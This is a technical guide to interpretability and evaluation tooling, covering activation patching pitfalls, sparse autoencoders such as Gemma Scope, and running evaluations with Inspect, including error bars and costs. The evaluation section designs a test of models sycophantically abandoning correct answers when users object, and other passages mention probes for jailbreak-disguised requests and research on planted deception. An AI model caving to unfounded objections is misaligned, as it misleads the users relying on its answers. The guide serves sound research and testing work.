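nnsight keeps each developer's own names for the parts of a model. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, offers a thin layer on top that standardizes them and runs automatic tests when a model loads. Such tests matter because the underlying software changes. Since version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models have returned their activations directly, whereas before they returned them as the first item of a package. Older code that asked for the first item could now get the activations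 of the first prompt alone, without any error message. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

Speed is rarely a reason to prefer one library over another when a team runs the model on its own machine. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed several libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs, using 32 sentences from the indirect-object task. They included baukit, a small set of tools for tracing and editing activations, but not bare PyTorch hooks. TransformerLens took longer to load a model because it converted the weights to its own format. TransformerBridge skips that conversion by default, so loading is probably faster today than the loading time given below.

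| | TransformerLens | nnsight | Plain PyTorch hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for | Learning, tutorials, studying individual heads | Unusual models, large models through NDIF | One simple intervention on one model |
| Loading Llama 3.1 8B in 2024 | 20.6 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds with baukit |
| Patching 32 sentences in 2024 | 0.33 seconds | 0.34 seconds | 0.35 seconds with baukit |
| Difference from the original model | Small rounding differences by default, larger changes in compatibility mode | None expected, since the original code runs | None expected, since the original code runs |

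NDIF adds a roughly constant communication delay but saves the time needed to load the model. In the same tests, it was faster than running the model locally for models above about 3 billion parameters. Teams that run large models on several of their own GPUs can instead use *vLLM-Lens*, which can also pass a probe's output to an evaluation.

According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, logits from the bridge usually match the original model's to within 0.00005 at 32-bit precision, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. At 16-bit precision, which many people use, differences up to 0.01 are normal. To tell rounding from a bug, the team can repeat the run at 64-bit precision, which shrinks rounding differences about a hundred-million-fold but doesn't change the size of differences caused by a bug.

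Larger differences come from a setting called compatibility mode, which simplifies the weights on loading, as older versions did. For example, it shifts all the logits to average zero. This leaves the logit difference between two names unchanged, but individual logits can't be compared between runs with the mode on and runs with it off. The mode also changes the residual stream, so a probe trained with one setting may fail with the other. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the mode for methods that split the logits into contributions from individual heads, where the raw weights give wrong answers, and advises against it when the results must match the original model.

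### Common errors and how to check for them

The choice of corrupted prompt can determine which components a team finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the indirect-object experiment on 500 prompts, patching one head at a time. When they changed the second mention of the giver, as in the example above, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the other two names, almost every version of the method detected all three. Changing the giver leaves Mary and John available as answers and affects only the choice between them, while changing the names exposes the heads that handle names. A team should therefore try more than one corruption and report the results of each.

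The method of corruption also affects the results. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by adding random noise to the tokens for the subject. Patching then showed a peak at a cluster of MLPs around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, the Colosseum, the clear peak disappeared. Across their tests, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with real text. In the indirect-object task, the name movers normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other, and restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only about half of the logit difference. With a replaced name, the same patch recovered all of it. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement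 wherever a suitable word of the same length exists.

They also advise against measuring the effect by the probability of the right answer. Once the corruption has lowered that probability to 3%, a harmful head can reduce it by at most three more percentage points, which is too small a change to distinguish from noise. The logit difference has no such lower limit. In their tests, they found both heads that work against the right answer using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

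A subtler error can arise when researchers patch only part of an activation. Many want to know which direction within an activation carries a concept, so they train a direction v to have the largest possible effect on the output and then patch only along v:

patched activation = original + (a − b) v,

where a and b measure how far the activations from the source prompt and the original prompt extend along v. Makelov and colleagues show how this can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Let u be a direction in which the two prompts differ by 10 but which the later layers ignore. Let w be a direction that the later layers respond to but in which the prompts don't differ, so that it normally plays no part in the choice. Training may settle on a mixture of the two,

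v = (u + w) / √2.

The prompts differ by 10/√2 along v, so the patch adds (10/√2) v = 5u + 5w. The 5u term has no effect on the later layers, so the output changes because of 5w. The w direction was inactive in both original runs, yet the patch makes v look like the place where the model stores the concept.

They found what they consider a real case in the indirect-object task. A trained direction in one MLP of GPT-2 small seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching along the direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP, including that direction, raised it by 8%. Other researchers dispute that a dormant pathway explains the result. Either way, the comparison shows that patching the direction alone greatly overstates the MLP's contribution.

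Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. This happens often in published work. One trained direction for the sentiment of movie reviews scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole activation scores 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the model's normal effect rather than produce the largest one, most of the excess disappeared. A team that reports an effect along a direction should also report the effect of the whole activation, which requires one more patched run. Patching whole activations, as in the worked example, avoids this error.

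Probes can mislead by reading something that merely correlates with the concept in the training data. If the repeated name is always John and always comes second, a probe for the name may have learned only the position. Wang and colleagues had to separate name from position in the heads that detect the repetition. They patched in the output of those heads from sentences where the name's position had changed, and this produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name and kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. This means the heads were passing along the repeated name's position and very little about which name it was.

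A team can guard against the same mistake by testing its probe on sentences that break the link, such as ones where John comes first or where the repeated name is new. It should also train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels. If that probe scores well above chance on held-out sentences, the test is flawed, perhaps because copies of the same sentence appear in both the training and test sets.

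## Using sparse autoencoders that others have trained

A team that knows which concept it is looking for can train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, needs no labels. It produces thousands of candidate features, and the team then works out what they mean. Large laboratories have released many trained autoencoders, so small teams can use them easily, but it is much less clear whether they do anything that simpler methods can't.

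### How a sparse autoencoder works

A neuron, which is a single number in one of the model's layers, often responds to many unrelated things, such as legal citations, Korean text and recipes. This makes it hard to find a concept by looking at individual neurons. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarizes the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than a layer has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

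A toy example shows how three concepts can share two numbers. Let their directions be

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation (−1, 1.73) is B at strength 2. You can't tell B from C by the first number alone. Multiplying the activation by each direction, number by number, and adding the results gives −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only B, at the right strength. This works less well when several concepts appear together. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the same calculation gives 0.5 for each, so it helps if only a few concepts are active at a time.

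A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a large number of activations. For an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training adjusts its weights to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a baseline, b_dec, from its input and compares the result with M patterns, one in each row of W_enc. It then adds b_enc, which shifts each match score up or down, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. A negative entry in b_enc therefore keeps a weak match from counting. The output, f, lists how strongly each feature is active. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as a set of probes without known labels.

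The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's strength by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to the baseline to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. The loss rises with the squared error of the reconstruction and, through the penalty, with the number and strength of active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

This penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. Suppose an activation consists of one pattern at strength 3, and the autoencoder assigns it strength a. The loss is (3 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder outputs 2.5 instead of 3. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features rather than their total strength. TopK autoencoders keep only the K strongest features. JumpReLU autoencoders set every feature below a learned threshold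 to zero, and their training loss includes a fixed penalty for each feature that remains.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, whose width is 3,584, an autoencoder with 16,384 features needs

2 × 16,384 × 3,584 ≈ 117 million weights,

plus about 20,000 numbers for b_enc and b_dec. It takes up 0.47 GB at 4 bytes per weight. An autoencoder with about a million features has 7.5 billion weights, nearly as many as the model it describes.

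### What a release saves

Training one autoencoder is affordable. Each autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours to train on one A100, using 500 million tokens of text. At Runpod's A100 rate, that would cost about $25. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder in Gemma Scope on 4 to 16 billion tokens. At the same speed, training on 4 billion tokens would take four days and cost about $200, and the resulting autoencoder would cover only one layer at one level of sparsity.

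The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 autoencoders counting versions with different sparsity levels. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes for each location in Gemma 2 9B, and renting that much disk space from Runpod would cost around $11,000 a month. A team that needs one layer could therefore train its own autoencoder, but a team that wants to compare layers or trace a computation through all of them depends on autoencoders that others have released.

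*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes for each of four locations in each of the model's 32 layers. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, after storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters to make it. Every base-model autoencoder in the release has a counterpart for the chat version, which is useful for studying refusals and other behavior that chat training produces.

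Some of these releases include transcoders, which use a sparse dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists a set of transcoders for four Qwen 3 models and adds new ones.

| Release | Models | Coverage | Features in each dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with a few layers of 27B | Three locations in every layer of 2B and 9B | 16,384 to about 1 million |
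| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Four locations in every layer, including transcoders | About 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Qwen 3 transcoders, 2025 | Qwen 3 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | MLPs | 163,840 |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | All Gemma 3 sizes, 270M to 27B | Three locations in every layer, plus transcoders | About 16,000 to 1 million |

### SAELens, Neuronpedia and circuit tracing

SAELens is a code library that downloads and runs released autoencoders. The user supplies the name of the release and the location in the model, as in the short example on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, and can then turn activations into feature strengths. Its support for new releases can lag. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) loaded Gemma Scope's autoencoders by name, but the version of SAELens it used couldn't load Gemma Scope's transcoders,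 so the transcoder files were chosen by hand, one for each layer.

The reconstruction is worth checking first. If x̂ is far from x on ordinary text, the team may have loaded an autoencoder for the wrong layer, or for the base model instead of the chat model.

Neuronpedia requires no code. On its *gemma-3-27b* page, users can choose a layer, browse its features, search their descriptions or open one at random. Each feature's page shows passages that activate it, with the relevant words highlighted. Users can also change a feature and see how the model's answer changes.

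A language model usually writes the descriptions of features, and some are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A team should read a feature's example passages before relying on its description.

Circuit tracing shows how features in different layers affect one another. The tool replaces each MLP with a transcoder and fixes the attention patterns at their values from the original run. According to Google DeepMind, this makes the direct connections between transcoder features linear. If an early feature has strength 4 and its connection to a later one has weight 0.5, it contributes 2 to the later feature's input. The tool computes these contributions for a prompt and draws them as an attribution graph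 from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

The user reads the graph, groups features that seem to have the same function and forms a hypothesis about how the model produced its answer. Since the graph describes the transcoders' approximation of the model, the user still has to test the hypothesis by changing the features in the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the released Qwen 3 transcoders to build such circuits. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests dictionaries with 16,000 features for circuit tracing because larger ones, though they give a richer analysis, can take a great deal of compute to run.

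### A project from start to finish

A team that wants to know how Gemma 3 4B recognizes harmful requests first has to pick a layer. Gemma Scope 2 has its widest choice of autoencoders at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. For finding features connected to a behavior, Google DeepMind recommends a residual stream autoencoder at one of these depths, with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. The team might start with the middle two depths and keep the one that works better.

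Next, the team writes a contrast set, say 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same style. It runs them all, averages each feature's strength over each group, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. A feature that averages 12 on the harmful requests and 0.5 on the harmless ones gets a score of 11.5. With 262,000 features to choose from, some will differ between the groups by chance, so the team should confirm the top few on requests it held back.

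It then reads the passages that activate those features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for a similar project and found that one of their best features responded to question marks. Their harmless examples included questions, while all their harmful ones were instructions. A probe trained on the same data could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected the formatting and started again.

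To find out whether a feature affects the model's behavior, the team changes it and lets the model continue. Decoding the altered features alone would also introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding the error back, which simplifies to

new activation = x + (α − f_i)d_i,

where f_i is the feature's current strength, α is the chosen one and d_i is its direction. The rest of the activation stays as it was.

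The team can now count how many harmless requests the model refuses as α increases. It also needs to check that the answers still make sense, since a large enough change will ruin any answer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. It combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. It chooses the best steering strength on half of the instructions and reports the score on the other half.

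Finally, the team compares the feature with a simpler direction, the difference in means computed from the same 200 requests. Armstrong and colleagues used this kind of direction for refusal. If adding it has the same effect, the autoencoder may have helped the team understand the behavior but wasn't necessary for controlling it. A plain written instruction and a randomly chosen feature are also easy to test.

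All this fits into a short program. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a larger version that labeled and tested dozens of features. For most of their datasets, it took under 24 hours on one machine with H100 processors. They developed the code on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with ordinary probes, as part of the MATS fellowship. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they found the features in Gemma 2 9B whose average strength differed most between the two answers, and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations.

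They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. To imitate a researcher who picks from several tools for each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the choices. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without autoencoder probes.

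"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested the expectation that autoencoders would help when data is scarce or unreliable, because a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. The experiments used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoders had no advantage on average under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, ordinary probes generally did better. One autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

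Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that combined features from all the tokens in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 tasks and found that much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time when the ordinary probes used only the last token, but 8.7% of the time when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

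Smith and colleagues tested probes on one safety task, detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary probe scored more than 0.999 on the new examples. Single features did much worse. Probes on about 20 features matched the ordinary probe on familiar kinds of data but did worse on unfamiliar kinds, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

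They also trained ordinary probes on the reconstruction x̂ instead of on x. On the unfamiliar examples, this lowered the AUROC by 0.048 with Gemma Scope and by 0.039 with autoencoders they had trained further on chat data. The autoencoders had evidently lost some of the information the probes used.

### Steering a model toward a concept

Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept, written by a language model. The scores below are averages over two layers in each model.

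| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection scores suggest that bad descriptions were a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to choose a feature, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a method that only counts words scored 0.914, so the detection task was fairly easy. Choosing features that were better detectors did not improve steering.

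Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the steering result in May 2026. They started with the features and looked for good labels, rather than starting with a concept and looking for its feature. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched the tags to features in Gemma 2 9B that were active on the same posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. On several forums, the steering scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still did better.

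The two studies answer different questions. AxBench tests whether an autoencoder can supply a concept chosen in advance, and autoencoders usually do this badly. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some features do steer the model toward the topic they seem to represent, when the researcher can choose which features to use. Their comparison with LoRA is rough because they reused its AxBench score, which came from different concepts. Their topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels.

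Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in production. Steering is useful for research because it can show whether a label describes what a feature does, which a team can't learn from a prompt.

### Features in models that have learned nothing

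Researchers often judge autoencoders by how easy their features are to describe. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions give a high interpretability score.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models that could not have learned any concepts. It replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. The scores were often similar to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. They fell almost to chance when a trained model received random noise in place of each word, so the test does not give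 every autoencoder a similar score.

The average interpretability score was probably measuring patterns in the text. A model with random weights still gives each word a consistent activation, and a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average score did not reflect this difference.

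Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and training could move it only a limited distance. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on the usual tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise changes to the model's knowledge. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. The result doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because only the directions were restricted and the partly random autoencoders could still learn a good deal.

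They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If real models are similar, a team looking for a rare concept, such as a seldom-used form of deception, may find no feature that represents it.

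A small team should also compare autoencoders against the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reaches the conclusion in its title by examining the ordinary parts of MLPs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, concludes that many transcoder features are essentially neurons.

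### Google DeepMind's change of priority and the case for discovery

After their own results and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that they would give less priority to basic research on autoencoders. They had hoped that a little more work would make models easy to understand, but no longer thought this likely. They suspected that the field had invested too much in the method, and planned to work on other subjects, including differences between models and planted deception. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, hoping others would find it useful.

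Smith and colleagues remained hopeful about using autoencoders to investigate puzzling behavior, and their own autoencoders had exposed the question-mark problem. *Position* (2025) defends autoencoders more generally. In tests of detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance, so supervised methods can learn it from examples. The paper argues that autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts the researcher didn't have in mind, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or an overlooked predictor of a health outcome.

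Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often differed from the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the sentences where they differed really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabeled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

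But they later found that the ordinary probe could expose the same labeling errors. In another dataset, they used an autoencoder feature to discover that AI-written text usually ended in a period and human text in a space. They could also find this by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most. The autoencoder still had practical advantages. Its features already had pages on Neuronpedia, and it could suggest several separate explanations, while a probe gives one combined direction.

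Both examples concern flaws in datasets, which are easier to confirm than hidden tendencies in a model. AuditBench came closer to testing whether tools help find unknown flaws in models, because its investigating agent had to find one, and the best tools used only text. A small team that wants to show that autoencoders help could run the same kind of comparison on one planted flaw, giving one group of investigators Neuronpedia and another only a chat window, with the same number of hours for each.

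## Building and running an evaluation with Inspect

Evaluations usually don't need access to a model's activations. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's library for running evaluations, sends questions to a model, scores the replies, and records the questions and replies. The team still has to decide what to measure and check that the scores are right.

### The parts of an evaluation

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide, every test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The Institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created the library.

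The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input, which is the text the model receives, and a target, which is the right answer or a marking guide. One of the UK AI Security Institute's examples tests whether models can keep track of what people believe. In one sample, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry after Noah has left. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target is "pantry".

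The solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the input and collects the reply. Others add instructions, extend the conversation over several turns or run the model as an agent. An agent works in a loop, choosing each step after looking at the result of the last. Agents need tools, which are functions the model can call, such as one that runs a command or searches the web. They also need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's commands can't damage the team's own computer. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the model searches a sandboxed system for a hidden piece of text and passes if its answer contains that text.

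The scorer compares the answer with the target. Inspect has ready-made scorers that look for a word, compare numbers, check whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, or use a second model to grade the answer.

Inspect saves every message, tool call and score in a log, which the team can read in a browser or turn into a table with one row per sample. Reading logs matters most with agents. An agent can score zero on every task because it is incapable or because the sandbox lacks a program the tasks require, and the score alone doesn't show which.

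Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, had its own framework and hesitated to give it up. Its *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* lists drawbacks of switching, including extra complexity, slower delivery of new features and possibly weeks of work to convert old tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026), Apollo switched after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Most of these drawbacks don't apply to a new team, which has nothing to convert.

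### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason.

1. Define the behavior so that two people would mark the same conversation the same way. Here, the first answer is right, the user only says that it seems wrong, and the final answer is wrong.
2. Write 200 factual questions with short, undisputed answers. They should be hard enough that the model is sometimes unsure.
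3. Write a solver that asks the question, saves the first answer, adds the objection and asks for a final answer. The Inspect guide has a very similar solver, which sends a hint if the model requests one.
4. Prepare a control run that replaces the objection with a neutral request for a final answer. Some models may change their answers simply because someone asks twice.
5. Choose a scorer.
6. Run ten questions and read all ten conversations.
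7. Run the full set on both models. Inspect can do this with one command and resume after an interruption.

One of Inspect's ready-made scorers can mark wrong answers as correct because it only checks whether the target appears anywhere in the reply. If the target is "Canberra" and the model backs down with "Sorry, it's Sydney, not Canberra", the reply is marked correct. The team can avoid this by telling the model to end with a line that starts with "ANSWER:" and comparing only that line. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect marks replies without the required line as incorrect, even if the answer is right, but records an invalid format as the reason, so the team can count them separately.

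The results might look like this, with illustrative numbers. The first answers come from the run with objections.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 180 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Right after a neutral request | 179 of 200 | 174 of 200 |
| Right after an objection | 160 of 200 (80%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| Gave up a right answer after an objection | 24 of 180 (13%) | 38 of 176 (22%) |
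| Corrected a wrong answer after an objection | 4 of 20 | 6 of 24 |

The neutral request made almost no difference, so the objection probably caused the drop. Both models changed right answers far more often than they corrected wrong ones. Model B seems more likely to change a right answer after an objection, but with 200 questions the difference could be partly chance.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions the team could have asked. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary between samples. For a proportion p on n questions, it is

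standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Model A got 80% of 200 questions right after an objection, so the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%. Since the number of questions is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. With 800 questions, the interval extends about 2.8 points either way.

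This formula understates the uncertainty of small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse when a model gets everything right, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the formula implies perfect certainty. The paper recommends the Wilson interval instead. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. Inspect can calculate it, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends it for right-or-wrong marks.

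A team can also reduce the error by asking each question several times and averaging the marks, because models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that K attempts per question multiply the variance, the square of the standard error, by

(1 + 2/K) / 3.

Four attempts at each question therefore halve the variance. Asking four times as many questions once each would cut it to a quarter for the same number of replies, so new questions are the better use of money if the team has time to write them. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the behavior under test and can make the differences between questions larger.

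In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) choose K by running 100 random questions ten times each and looking for a value at which the remaining variation between attempts is small compared with the variation between questions.

Related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the team had written 40 facts in five wordings each, and the model got all five wordings of each fact right or all five wrong, the test would in effect have 40 questions, and the standard error would be 6.3 points instead of 2.8. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Inspect makes the same correction if the team labels the groups.

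### Comparing two models

Model A scored 8 points higher than Model B after an objection. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error for the difference of

√(2.8² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.3 points,

and an interval from about −0.3 to 16.3. It includes zero, so the team couldn't rule out that the models are equally good.

But both models answered the same questions, and this calculation ignores that. A paired comparison looks at each question separately.

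| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 132 | 28 |
| **Model A wrong** | 12 | 28 |

The difference is +1 on the 28 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 12 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 160. The average is 16/200, again 8 points. The variance of the differences is 40/200 − 0.08² = 0.194, so the standard error is √(0.194 / 200), or about 3.1 points. The interval now runs from 1.9 to 14.1 and excludes zero.

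The replies are the same in both calculations. Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models, and comparing the models question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. Miller recommends pairing, as do Abbas and colleagues. Pairing requires the marks for each question, so a team that wants others to compare new models with its results should publish those marks along with the averages.

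A team can estimate before it starts whether a test has enough questions. At the usual 5% significance level, a test will detect a real difference four times out of five if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. With 200 questions and this much disagreement between the models, 2.8 standard errors is 8.7 points. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. A team that writes 50 questions over a weekend can detect only large differences.

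### What a run costs

The cost of a run is

samples × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose the first question takes 150 tokens and the reply 100. The second request resends the conversation with the objection added, which takes 300 tokens, and gets another 100-token reply. Each sample then uses 450 input and 200 output tokens and costs a little over a cent. The 400 samples in the objection and control runs cost $4.64 in total. Running each sample four times costs $18.56.

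Reasoning can cost much more than the answers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, billed at the output price, the four repeats cost about $147. Two models at that price would use most of a $400 hackathon budget. Using another model to grade the answers adds to the cost.

Agents cost even more, because each step resends the earlier steps. An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each one sends 2.55 million input tokens in total, which costs about $20 per task at full price. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for recently stored text, which would reduce the input cost to about $1.30, before any storage charge. Inspect uses this discount by default with Anthropic's models. It can also stop a sample when it reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or dollars, in case an agent gets stuck in a loop overnight.

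Prices for a given level of performance have been falling quickly, though estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices for a given score fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold on a harder set. Falling prices help teams that need a model with a fixed level of ability, such as one for grading or for trying out code. They help less with the newest models. For example, Anthropic charges only 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

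### Inspect Evals and its changing rules

A team can often find an existing test in Inspect Evals, a separate project that collects tests written for Inspect. Allaire announced the project in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in November 2024, with dozens of tests. The Institute worked on it with Arcadia Impact, a London organization, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. By May 2026, it had more than 120 tests on subjects such as coding, cybersecurity, mathematics and resistance to misuse.

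Volunteers wrote many of these tests. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week rounds in which one project manager supervised five to ten engineers, who converted tests from published papers and checked each other's work. The engineers ran a frontier model on part of each test and investigated if the score differed by more than 5% from the published one. Such differences were fairly common, often because the original paper had left out settings such as the temperature. To save money, contributors could use a random subset costing no more than $100, or 10% to 20% of the questions. A subset of 200 questions is small for this purpose, because if the true score is 80%, chance alone would put the result more than 5 points away about one time in thirteen.

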